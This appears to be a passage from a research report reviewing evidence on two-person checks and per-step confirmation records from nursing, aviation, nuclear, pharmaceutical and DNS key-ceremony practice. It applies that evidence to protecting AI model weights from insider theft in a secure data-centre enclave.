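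| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses a mistake | Mistakes that survive if N is 5% | Mistakes that survive if N is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 5 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 10 | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 19 | 15 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 53 | 51 |
| Complete | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Each of the three middle formulas adds to N a fraction of the gap between N and 100%, or certain failure. The fraction is a twentieth for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and a half for high. If N is 5%, for example, high dependence adds half of the remaining 95 percentage points, which brings the miss rate to 52.5%.

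The last column shows what a company gains from a much better checker. If the two checks are independent, cutting the miss rate from 5% to 1% removes four of the five remaining mistakes. If they are highly dependent, it removes only about two of 53. On this model, a company whose checks are highly dependent should separate the two people before it looks for more careful ones.

A third person also helps less than expected. If the third check depends on the second as strongly as the second depends on the first, about 28 mistakes still get through. Three fully independent people would let through one mistake in 40,000 tasks.

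Swain and Guttmann give an example of how wrong simple multiplication can be. Three tasks have error rates of 1, 3 and 5 in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of 15 in a billion that all three fail, which Swain and Guttmann consider unbelievably low for most human activities. If dependence is low between the first two tasks and high between the last two, the chance is about 27 in a million, nearly 1,800 times higher.

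### Where the levels come from

The numbers in the formulas are expert judgements. Swain and Guttmann chose points on the scale that would give believable answers for the usual range of nuclear tasks. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it made joint failures look too unlikely. They also dropped an earlier version that put low, moderate and high dependence at about 25%, 50% and 75% of the way to certain failure, because the jump from zero to low was too big. They called the replacement values "interim" and doubted that anyone would ever fully solve the problem.

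Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that THERP's dependency values had no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than four decades. Analysts must also judge the level of dependency from factors such as how closely the tasks are related and how near they are in time and place, so one analyst could predict 19 surviving mistakes and another 53 for the same pair of technicians.

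Yang and Park have started to estimate dependence from experiments. They counted how often students raising the power of a simulated reactor failed at a later action after failing at an earlier one. If the first action failed in 20 runs and the second also failed in 10 of those, they would estimate the degree of dependence at about 50%, because they assume the second action would rarely fail on its own.

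The eight pairs of actions in the worked results had degrees of dependence from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of about 14%. However, each estimate rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed, and the list leaves out any pairs that never failed together, which would have scored zero. The same student also performed both actions, so the estimates don't directly measure how well one person checks another.

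Newer guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, relies less on fixed levels of dependence. Analysts first decide whether two failures are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. For those in between, they can model how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. This makes the reasoning easier to examine, though the analysis probably still takes considerable judgement.

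Swain and Guttmann thought their estimates were good enough for comparing equipment, procedures and working practices within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. A company can use the formulas in the same way, to see which of two checking arrangements is likely to be better, but it shouldn't treat "53 in 10,000" as a forecast.

### What hospitals have found

Most of the direct evidence on second checks comes from hospitals, where two nurses often check a drug before one of them gives it to a patient. A 2012 review by Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara found this evidence weak, and so did *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues. The 2020 review found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of these three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often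 nurses made the checks. None of the 13 looked at harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show whether double checks work.

Even when a second check reduces errors, the absolute reduction can be small. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses when two nurses checked and 2.98 when one did. That is a reduction of more than a quarter, but of less than one error per 1,000 doses.

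*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks in a simulation with planted errors. One error was a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Seven of the 21 double-check pairs detected it, compared with two of the 22 single-check pairs. The second check seems to have helped, but two-thirds of the pairs who used it still missed the error. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a first nurse who had doubts.

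*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found nine studies outside medicine: two from aviation, three on chemical manufacturing tasks, and four from psychology that used proofreading and visual searches. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Most of the studies were only of fair quality, and nine is few for a practice that so many industries use. Watson and Sides observed that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite the lack of evidence.

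### When the second person already knows the answer

These poor results could mean that second checks don't work, or that people rarely do them properly. A study in a Sydney children's hospital gives some support to the second explanation. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), an opinion article against mandatory double checks, draws on this study, which Westbrook's own team published in 2021. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses, and recorded how the nurses made each check. A reviewer who didn't know whether a second nurse had checked a dose then compared that dose with the patient's chart.

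The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Its policy barred nurses from giving each other details of the drug before the check and set out the steps in a flow chart. The nurses independently checked 36 doses, or 1%. For 92.5%, they made a primed check, in which one nurse had already given the other details such as the drug's name. The remaining 231 doses had an incomplete check or none.

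There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without. After adjusting for differences in nurses, patients and ward conditions, the researchers estimated that double checks reduced the odds of an error by 11%. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The comparison group was small, and nurses may have skipped the check when a dose seemed simple. The researchers also counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, including some that a second nurse probably couldn't have prevented.

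Checks that nurses chose to make had better results. Double checks were optional for another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk drugs, and nurses made them for 416. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so independence can't explain the difference. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help because they are unsure gets a more careful check than a nurse who is following a rule. But the nurses who asked may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

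Independent checks are probably rare elsewhere too. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, analysed the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. Of these, 63% required independent checks, but only 26% explained how to do a check or why independence mattered. In a survey of 48 medication safety officers, 4% said practice always followed policy. One officer thought nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

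Nurses at the Sydney hospital made almost no independent checks even though it had a detailed policy, so better policies might help but may not be enough. A completed record doesn't prove that a check was independent, because nurses can document one that wasn't, as *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) cautions.

People sometimes skip steps in a double check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation in which hospital staff had to find hazards and give an opioid, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error and passed it. In the other 15, they presumably skipped that step. A stricter procedure might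 prevent skipped steps, but it would help less when nurses look at a mistake and don't recognise it.

### When the check is independent

Until recently, nobody had properly tested whether two nurses checking independently catch more errors than one. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a randomised trial by Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, did so with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in pairs in 41 two-hour simulations, and each pair did both single and double checking, in random order. The researchers planted errors in the medicines, giving the nurses 640 opportunities to detect an error across 1,160 doses.

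Nurses who checked alone detected 66.3% of the errors, and pairs who checked independently detected 77.7%. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher with two nurses. Only experienced nurses benefited, detecting 82.5% with independent double checks and 63.2% alone. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 67.0% with double checks and 73.0% alone, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

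The trial's results allow a rough estimate of how dependent the two nurses' checks were. A nurse working alone missed 33.7% of the errors. If two nurses' misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 11%, but the pairs missed 22.3%. On THERP's scale, that is a dependence of about 49%, almost exactly the high level, even though each nurse made a separate check. For experienced nurses, the same calculation gives about 17%, close to the moderate level. It gives no sensible answer for early-career nurses, because the pairs did worse than one nurse alone.

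These estimates are approximate because they use averages across many nurses and types of error. Two checkers can still rely on each other when a procedure stops them from sharing information. Reduced effort probably accounts for part of the apparent dependence, since early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of checking in pairs. Its 198 participants worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for trains on the wrong route in a rail control simulation. Pairs who checked independently identified misrouted trains more accurately than pairs who checked together. Interruptions had no measurable effect on accuracy.

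This evidence supports the preference for independent checks and comes from a field closer to engineering than nursing. But it compares two kinds of double check, so it doesn't show that either is better than one person working alone.

McMullan and colleagues also found that people were more accurate when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to combine and analyse them. Pfeiffer (2020) makes a similar distinction for medicines, defining a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. Noticing that the prescription itself is wrong takes critical thinking. The weight-based error in the study by Douglass and colleagues was of this kind, so a nurse could compare the label with the prescription perfectly and still miss it.

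ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, which defends selective use of double checks, cites higher detection rates. In one study it lists, independent checks caught 95% of errors regardless of workload, while a review of anaesthesia errors gave a rate of 58%. The 5% miss rate in the opening calculation therefore has some support, but it is at the optimistic end of the range. If a checker misses a third of errors, as single nurses in the 2026 trial did, 34 of the 100 mistakes remain even if the two checks are fully independent.

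### Time spent on double checks

In the Sydney study, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. This excludes the time the first nurse spent looking for someone and the disruption to the second nurse's work. Halligan and colleagues report that the researchers estimated a 340-bed hospital giving 1,800 doses a day used 133 nurse-hours a day for second checks, at a cost of about £1.3 million a year. Westbrook now estimates about 300 hours a day for a hospital that gives more than 3,000 doses. The higher number of doses explains part of the increase. In the 2026 trial, independent checks added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

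Whether a second check is worthwhile depends on how many errors it catches and how harmful they are. At 6.4 minutes each, 10,000 checks take about 1,070 hours. If nurses made errors in 1% of doses and an independent second nurse caught 95% of them, the hospital would spend about 11 hours on checks for each error caught, or about 22 hours if there were high dependence between the two nurses. That time could be justified for a drug that kills at the wrong dose but wasted on a skin cream.

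Some hospitals have dropped the requirement. Westbrook cites an evaluation by Konwinski and colleagues of a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, the researchers found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths in hospital. Other practices on the unit could have changed over the same period, though, and serious errors may be too rare for a rise to be detectable in a single unit. Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) is the protocol for a UK study of whether hospitals can feasibly drop unnecessary double checks.

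By contrast, *Medical error in neonatal units* (2026), a survey of 89 Italian units, suggests that double-checking more drugs reduces errors. Units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units that made no double checks didn't differ significantly from those that checked every drug, which is hard to explain if the checks caused the difference. The units also reported their own errors, and some may have introduced checks because they already had a problem.

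### From the ward to the server room

The hospital findings apply most directly to simple comparisons. Matching a serial number to a work order is much like matching a drug label to a prescription. The rail experiment gives some reason to keep the two people's checks independent for these comparisons too. Deciding whether a firmware script is safe is closer to spotting a wrong prescription, so a company should expect a second person to miss more errors.

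In the 2026 trial, about half the doses contained an error, and the nurses knew they were in a study. Technicians encounter errors much less often, so habituation will probably make them catch a smaller share.

Rare errors also make it hard for a company to learn how good its checks are. At 500 repairs a year and a 1% error rate, technicians make five mistakes a year. If the checker's miss rate is 5%, one mistake would get past the checker every four years if the checks were independent, and two or three a year under high dependence. The company would need several years of records to tell these cases apart, and it would also have to discover the mistakes its checkers had missed.

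**Unfamiliar tasks.** The trial gives some reason to choose experienced second checkers, but five years of nursing isn't the same as having done a particular job before. When a company installs a new kind of server, even its senior technicians may not recognize a mistake. Two people with the same gap in their knowledge are likely to miss the same things, so a checker from a different team might be more useful here than a second technician with the same training, though none of these studies tested that.

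Multiplying two error rates makes sense only if the errors happen more or less at random, which deliberate acts do not. If a technician's partner looks away for 5% of a repair, an honest mistake goes unseen about one time in 20, but a thief who waits for such a moment is almost certain to go unnoticed. If the partner is helping the thief, the two people's failures are completely dependent and the check catches nothing.

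All 82 English hospital trusts required double checks for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids. Halligan and colleagues note that hospitals use these checks partly to stop people diverting the drugs for misuse. The studies of double checks measured mistakes, so they don't show how much theft the checks prevent or deter. A hospital that drops a check because it catches few mistakes could therefore lose protection against theft without knowing how much.

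The same caution applies to the voluntary checks in Sydney. A company might reasonably let technicians decide when a routine repair needs a second check, since they often know when they are unsure. It can't leave that decision to them for work that gives access to the weights, because someone who plans to copy the weights won't ask for a check.

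## Do per-step confirmation records reduce assumed verification?

In the hypothetical server replacement in a Weight Enclave, three people approved the removal of server 18, but nobody checked whether its drives were blank. A per-step confirmation record, in which named people confirm each step as they do it, makes such gaps easier to see. The guard would have seen from an empty line next to "drives blank" that a confirmation was missing, provided someone had thought to put that line on the form.

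Nobody appears to have directly tested whether per-step confirmation records reduce assumed verification. The closest evidence suggests that itemised lists help people find errors, but that people confirm many items without looking at them. The benefit of a record therefore probably depends on what people must do to complete each entry.

### Forms of confirmation

The simplest record is one signature at the end of the job. If a problem appears later, the signature identifies someone to ask, but it doesn't show whether a step was skipped, and the signer may not fully remember the work they are confirming.

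Initials and a time beside each step reveal omissions that a single signature for the whole procedure would not. For example, *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* examined 187 surgical checklists with 22 items each and found that staff had left 669 of the 4,114 items (16%) unmarked. Staff had skipped the whole final section 39 times, three times as often as the middle one.

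A tick is weaker evidence of a check than a typed value, because people can tick a box without looking. If a colleague has to enter the last four digits of a drive's serial number, someone who hasn't looked has only about one chance in 10,000 of guessing them. But if the number is printed on the work order, or the first person's entry is still on the screen, the colleague can copy the digits without looking at the drive. The system should therefore hide the digits until the colleague has entered them, or ask for something that can be read only at the rack, such as a random code on a sticker beside the drive.

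The recorded value also has to show whether the condition being verified was met. Both custodians in the Weight Enclave example could have entered "18" correctly, since the rack and the outdated work order both showed that number. According to DOE's *Assessing Independent Verification*, part of a 1996 standard, each check has to identify the component and establish both its required and its actual position. For the old drives, the required state was "blank" and the actual state was unknown. Watson and Sides similarly recommend checklists that specify which values to check and against which sources.

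With a scan, a machine makes the comparison, so boredom or deference to a senior colleague doesn't affect it. A photograph keeps evidence that someone else can examine later, though the SL5 draft may not allow cameras in a Red Zone.

The strictest form is a system that blocks further work until both people have confirmed. The maintenance software described in IFS's *Sign Off Task* does this for whole tasks, which are complete only when everyone required has signed. If a task needs both a certifier and an independent inspector, nobody can add steps or parts after the certifier signs.

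| Form of record | Failure it can prevent | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| One signature at the end | Nobody takes responsibility for the job | The signer assumes that others did each step |
| Initials and time at each step | A step goes missing unnoticed | People initial steps they didn't check |
| A value read from the equipment | Someone confirms without looking | They copy the value, or it answers the wrong question |
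| Scan or photograph | Someone misreads a label | They scan a copy of the label |
| A block until both confirm | Work continues after a skipped check | Both enter whatever clears the block |

### The internet's root-key ceremony

One of the most thorough per-step records comes from the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical internet addresses. Computers use cryptographic signatures to check that the system's answers are genuine, and those signatures ultimately depend on one key at the system's top level, the root. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) uses this key at formal ceremonies about four times a year.

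Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), a ceremony administrator leads the key ceremony, and an internal witness observes and attests that everyone followed the procedure. Neither may be alone in the ceremony room or the safe room. Separate controllers hold the combinations to the two safes, one for the hardware security modules that contain the key and one for the credentials that activate them. A normal ceremony also requires credentials from three of seven outside volunteers, called crypto officers, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*.

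Before a key signing ceremony, staff write a script that details each role's steps. In *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023), Duane Wessels of Verisign describes how witnesses add their initials and the time as the work proceeds.

Wessels also describes the step that best guards against assumed verification. Verisign sends IANA a file of keys that need signing, and the people in the room have to make sure that nobody has replaced it. The signing computer hashes the file and displays the hash as 32 unusual words, beginning with "ringbolt" and "sardonic" in one ceremony. A Verisign representative, whose identity the staff have verified, then reads out the words for the file Verisign sent. The others compare these with the words on the screen, and the administrator continues only if they match.

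This check compares two separate sources, the file that left Verisign and the file in the room. It also makes a mismatch easy to notice, because changing even one character of the file would change nearly all of the 32 words. Two serial numbers may differ by only one digit, which a tired listener can miss.

Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018) lists 63 numbered steps, each with a space for initials and a time. The administrator reads each step aloud, performs it and announces the time, which the witness writes down and initials. Anyone who thinks something is wrong should interrupt at once, which gives junior participants explicit permission to challenge the administrator. Work resumes only when the participants agree on a solution.

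The script records the numbers on tamper-evident bags in two ways, and the second is harder to complete from memory or habit. After a security controller takes the security module out of the safe, the administrator reads out the number on its bag, and the witness compares it with the number from the previous ceremony. But the expected number is printed in the script the administrator is holding, so an administrator could read it from the page instead of the bag and the witness would still initial it. When the module goes back into a bag at the end, the script has a blank space for the number. The administrator has to read the new bag's number, hold the bag up for everyone to see, and wait while the witness writes the number down.

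Both organisations expect errors. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling*, staff respond to a misstep or script error by consulting the people present, agreeing on a plan and documenting the exception. Packet Clearing House has a form for exceptions, and one step in its 2018 script exists because of a data problem at two earlier ceremonies. People who can record a deviation without embarrassment have less reason to initial a step they didn't perform as written.

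Outsiders can check the record too. After the ceremony of 12 August 2026, IANA published the annotated script, footage from three cameras and the computers' logs on its page *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026). Anyone who doubts that an initialed step was done can watch the footage of it. An AI company could not publish footage of a Weight Enclave, but it could let a separate team or an outside auditor compare a sample of entries with other evidence.

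The ceremonies are evidence that a demanding record is workable, but IANA hasn't published a comparison of error rates with and without one. The ceremonies also differ from data-centre work in ways that favour careful checking. A routine ceremony takes about three hours, and IANA tries to set the date six months ahead. One in 2022 took 14 people six hours with a 54-page script, according to slides by Ondřej Filip. The participants know that the public is watching, and a crypto officer who attends twice a year is unlikely to get bored. Technicians who replace several drives a week would soon stop paying attention to such a script.

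### Drug-manufacturing records

US drug manufacturers keep per-step records for routine work, so their rules are a closer match for a data centre. *Batch production and control records* (21 CFR 211.188), a federal rule dating from 1978, requires a record for every batch of a drug.

Each batch record starts with an accurate copy of the approved master instructions, which someone has to check, date and sign. This addresses the mistake at Minot, where crews worked from a list that didn't show a late change. The manufacturer then documents that it completed "each significant step", and identifies who performed it and who directly supervised or checked it. If a machine performs the step, the manufacturer has to identify who checked the machine's work.

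This prevents one kind of assumed verification, where two people each think the other was the checker. But the word "or" allows a supervisor to take the checker's place, and a supervisor may be responsible for several steps at once. The rule doesn't require the second person to check independently or enter their own reading. It requires dates but no times, so a record filled in at the end of a shift can look the same as one filled in step by step.

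A newer rule for medical gases, 21 CFR 213.189, is slightly more specific. In the copy on CustomsMobile, it requires the "dated signature or initials" of the people who perform each significant step and of those who supervise or check it.

The older rule's strongest protection comes from the other information it requires, such as the weights and measures of the ingredients, laboratory results and specimens of the labels. Manufacturers also have to compare the actual yield with the theoretical yield. If the ingredients should make 500,000 tablets and the line produces 450,000, the yield is 90%, and someone has to account for the difference even if every step has two signatures. An AI company can do a similar calculation with drives. If 40 drives have left the racks this month, the drives destroyed and the drives in the safe should total 40.

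### Itemised checks compared with general ones

No published experiment appears to compare pairs who confirm each step with pairs who sign once at the end. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run, since researchers could randomly assign pairs to one of the two kinds of record and plant errors in the work. Two medical studies come closest, but both concern individuals checking with an itemised list.

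In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, participants interpreted electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity) and then verified their own answers. They made an average of 1.5 errors per trace. With a checklist, they corrected only 0.27 errors per trace (roughly 18%), but this was still more than the 0.04 (roughly 3%) they corrected when a prompt told them to think analytically. Eye tracking showed that people using the checklist spent longer verifying and looked at more of the trace, so it changed what they did as well as what they wrote down.

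*Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy* tested whether an itemised checklist helped people find errors planted in treatment plans. Eight physicists found 27 of 40 errors without the checklist and 35 of 40 with it. They all used the checklist second, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Fourteen trainees were split into two groups. Those without the checklist found 21 of 40 errors and those with it found 21 of 30, but the difference was not statistically significant.

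These results support specific instructions, such as "compare the serial number with the alert", over general ones, such as "check everything is in order". They don't show whether recording the answer helps, or whether a second person would be less likely to rely on the first.

### Barcode scans on hospital wards

Barcode systems for medicines combine three of the forms in the table. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug. The system then compares both with the prescription, warns of a mismatch, and records the time.

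Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, observed about 14,000 doses at a US hospital on units with and without the bar-code system. Errors other than wrong timing affected 11.5% of doses without the system and 6.8% with it, a relative reduction of 41%. Potentially harmful errors fell by about half. The hospital didn't randomise the units and introduced electronic drug charts together with the scanners, so the reduction can't all be attributed to scanning.

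This is the strongest evidence here for changing how people confirm a step. It also supports having a machine make the comparison instead of a person, but it provides little evidence about a second person's signature.

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel et al., 2008) identified 15 types of workaround among nurses using such systems, including scanning a spare copy of a patient's barcode instead of the wristband. Many had practical causes, such as damaged labels and failing scanners. Nurses also overrode the system's alerts for about 10% of the drugs they charted. A technician could similarly scan a printed sheet of server barcodes instead of the servers, and the log would show every scan as correct. The company should attach the only scannable label to the equipment and replace damaged labels quickly.

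### Surgical checklists

Teams using the World Health Organization's surgical checklist confirm items before anaesthesia (sign-in), before the first cut (time-out) and before the patient leaves the operating room (sign-out). Two large studies of the checklist had very different results.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 after it at eight hospitals worldwide. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the rate of major complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other improvements at the hospitals may have contributed.

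Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied a much larger group in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They compared more than 100,000 operations before the checklist with a similar number after it, at 101 hospitals. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

Ontario hospitals reported almost always using the checklist. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial that the most likely explanation for the null result was that staff hadn't really used it. This is plausible, but people could use the same argument to excuse any failed checklist, so it needs evidence about what teams do when they complete the form.

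In *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance*, observers watched surgical teams and recorded separately whether they read each checklist item aloud, checked it visually, and confirmed it verbally. On average, teams read out the items 86% of the time and confirmed them verbally 76% of the time, but visually checked them only 41% of the time. At the time-out, for example, they confirmed the name of the procedure in 84% of cases and visually checked it in 31%.

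So in many of these cases, someone said yes to an item that nobody had just looked at, though some will have checked it earlier or already known the answer. A record with a tick for each item would count every verbal confirmation as a successful check, and a manager reading it would overestimate how much checking took place. This is probably the best available measurement of how large the gap between confirming and checking can be.

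The surgical studies can't show whether per-step confirmation records reduce assumed verification in data centres. Teams using the checklist also introduce themselves and discuss expected problems, which may save lives without affecting assumed verification. Since death after surgery has many causes, a checklist could also catch wrong labels reliably and still have almost no effect on the death rate.

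### Checklists in the cockpit

Airline pilots have used spoken checklists for decades. One pilot reads an item, such as the flap setting, and the other looks at the instrument and states what it shows. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports 899 deviations from procedure observed on 60 airline flights. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring, and 314 involved the flying procedures themselves.

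Some pilots responded to a checklist item without looking at the instrument, and some ran through a list from memory. Dismukes and Berman attribute much of this to how attention and habit work rather than to carelessness. Most of the deviations were minor and all the flights landed safely, so the counts of deviations don't measure danger.

Pilots confirm a step by stating a value, which should be better than ticking a box. But the correct value is the same on most flights, so they can say it without looking. A data centre can avoid this problem by having staff record a drive's serial number, since every drive has a different one. An entry like "status light: green" has the same problem, because the answer is green on almost every visit.

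### Objections to per-step records

People may complete the record in batches, and some software makes this convenient. Nexus documents a system in which two officers must sign certain tasks, with an option to sign many objects at once. This may be harmless for routine objects, but using it for ten steps of a repair reduces the per-step record to one signature at the end. The company can remove the option and require a different reading for each important step. If the form interrupts the work too often, though, technicians may write the readings on scrap paper and enter them all later. In that case, requiring fewer entries is better than making the software stricter.

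People can also make entries up. In 1992 the NRC warned in an information notice, *Falsification of Plant Records*, that staff at several nuclear plants may have falsified logs. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to the Indian manufacturer Wockhardt after an inspector found unofficial records, torn in half, in a waste area. The records covered about 75 batches of injectable drugs, and some showed more defects than the limits allowed. The official records for those same batches had the required entries but falsely said that the batches had passed.

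A value that comes straight from a scanner or the server is harder to fake than initials, and a company can compare entries with door records or look for impossible timing. But two people can still be dishonest, however the form is designed. The Wockhardt case also suggests that production pressure can lead staff to keep a second, truthful set of notes, because they still need to know what happened.

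Another objection is that filling in the form takes attention away from the work. In *Enhancing patient safety in radiotherapy*, a second therapist signed a 16-item electronic checklist for 94% of new treatments. Most of the seven therapists surveyed took at least five minutes to complete it, and two called the workload excessive. For an escort, the time matters less than having to look away. An escort who looks down to type a serial number stops watching the technician's hands, and a dishonest technician knows exactly when this will happen.

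The root-key ceremony avoids some of this by having one person perform the steps, another keep the record and several others watch. An AI company won't send that many people to every repair, but it can tell the technician to step back from the rack whenever the escort makes an entry. This takes a few seconds per entry, which is another reason to keep the list short, as Watson and Sides advise.

Finally, managers can use records to shift blame. They may add a signature to a form to identify someone to discipline rather than to catch problems. Staff who understand this have reason to sign what protects them and leave out awkward details. The remedy is to treat honest errors as information about the procedure, as the ceremonies do with their exception forms. That is harder in a system that also has to catch thieves, because the same entry may later be evidence against someone. A company can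 promise to punish false entries but not reported mistakes, but staff will believe this only after they have seen the company keep its promise.

Better forms also can't make up for a lack of expertise. AHRQ, a US health-research agency, distinguishes slips, which are lapses of attention, from mistakes, which often come from lack of experience or training. Checklists mainly reduce slips. Microsoft's digital escorts could have initialled every command they pasted and still not have known which ones were harmful.

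### A ten-step drive replacement

Suppose a drive fails in a storage server in a Weight Enclave, and the warranty requires the manufacturer's technician to install the replacement. Two custodians stay with the technician throughout. The record below is a hypothetical design based on the evidence above.

| Step | Who confirms | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the job | One custodian | Failed drive's serial number, which the system copies from the server's alert |
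| 2. Check in the technician | Guard | Identity, and a list of tools and devices |
| 3. Enter the room | Door system | Names and times, recorded automatically |
| 4. Identify the failed drive | Both custodians, separately | Rack position, and serial number read from the drive's front label |
| 5. Remove the drive | One custodian | Scan of the removed drive, and the time |
| 6. Seal the drive in a tamper-evident bag | Both custodians | Drive's serial number, bag number, and who now holds the bag |
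| 7. Fit the new drive | One custodian | Scan, which the system compares with the list of approved drives |
| 8. Test the server | Server | Test result and firmware version, recorded automatically |
| 9. Check out the technician | Guard | Each item compared with the list from step 2, and the time |
| 10. Destroy the old drive | One custodian from the repair and one who took no part | Condition of the seal, bag number, serial number read again, and time of destruction |

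Only three steps need a two-person confirmation. At step 4, a mistake could take a healthy drive out of service and lose data. At step 6, the drive goes out of sight for the first time, so this is the last easy moment to notice that someone has swapped it. After step 10, nobody can inspect the drive. The other steps either produce a record automatically or leave something a person can check later.

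At step 4, each custodian enters the serial number without seeing the other's entry or the number from the alert. The storage software takes the drive offline only if all three numbers match. If they don't, the custodians stop and call a supervisor. The system shouldn't let them keep trying until the numbers match, because the second custodian would soon ask the first what to type. If the label is unreadable, they record an exception and agree with the supervisor on another way to identify the drive.

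Step 1 is important even though it has only one confirmation. In the earlier example, the custodians followed a work order that nobody had updated. Taking the serial number from the server's own alert avoids this problem because the company doesn't have to keep two documents consistent.

The scan at step 7 shows only that the new drive has an approved number. Someone could have tampered with its firmware before delivery, so a qualified team has to test the drive before adding it to the approved list.

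Step 10 brings in a new person because the two custodians from the repair believe they know what is in the bag. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* says that checklists for intercepting errors are often most effective when the person who did the work doesn't take part. The new person reads the bag number and the drive's serial number aloud from the objects, and the custodian from the repair compares them with the record from step 6. If the company can't destroy drives on site, it needs the same kind of entry at each handover. IANA has all couriers of its key material initial the package before they leave and verify the tamper-evident bags when they arrive.

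## Can these controls stop a determined insider, and what do they cost?

A two-person rule works only if at least one of the pair is honest and able to notice what the other is doing. Two custodians who plan to steal a drive together can agree on every entry in a per-step record, and the record will look correct. How well the rule stops a determined insider therefore depends on how hard it is to recruit, deceive or intimidate a partner.

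### What a second person adds against malice

An engineer who can access the weights alone can steal them without involving anyone else. Under a two-person rule, the same engineer has to recruit, deceive or coerce a colleague. Recruiting is risky because the colleague can report the approach before any theft takes place. If half the staff would report it, a thief who asked someone at random would have a 50% chance of being reported, though a careful thief would reduce that risk by choosing whom to ask.

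The second person is also a witness, which may deter some people. Schrock says signed approvals in software don't prevent collusion but leave signed evidence naming everyone who took part. Nobody appears to have measured how many thefts this deters. The risk of being identified probably matters less to someone who plans to flee the country or is acting under threat.

A rough calculation shows how much the need for a partner could help. Suppose each custodian has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights, independently of the others. The figure is invented, but it allows a comparison:

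| Number of custodians | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance that at least two are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |

With 13 custodians, a company that requires two people is about 17 times less likely to employ enough willing thieves than a company that requires only one. With 50, it is about four times less likely. This is a reason to keep the top tier small, even though a larger tier makes it easier to find a second person at night.

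The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that two willing thieves would discover each other. But it also treats custodians' loyalties as independent, which is too optimistic when an intelligence agency has recruited one of them. That custodian can tell the agency which colleagues are in debt or angry with the company, and so help it recruit a second.

### Collusion, deception and coercion

Two people who both want to steal the weights may be friends or share a grievance. If an outside organisation has recruited them separately, neither has to risk approaching a colleague.

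A thief can also deceive an honest partner who knows less about the work. Microsoft's digital escorts faced this risk whenever they pasted commands they couldn't evaluate, and paying closer attention wouldn't have helped.

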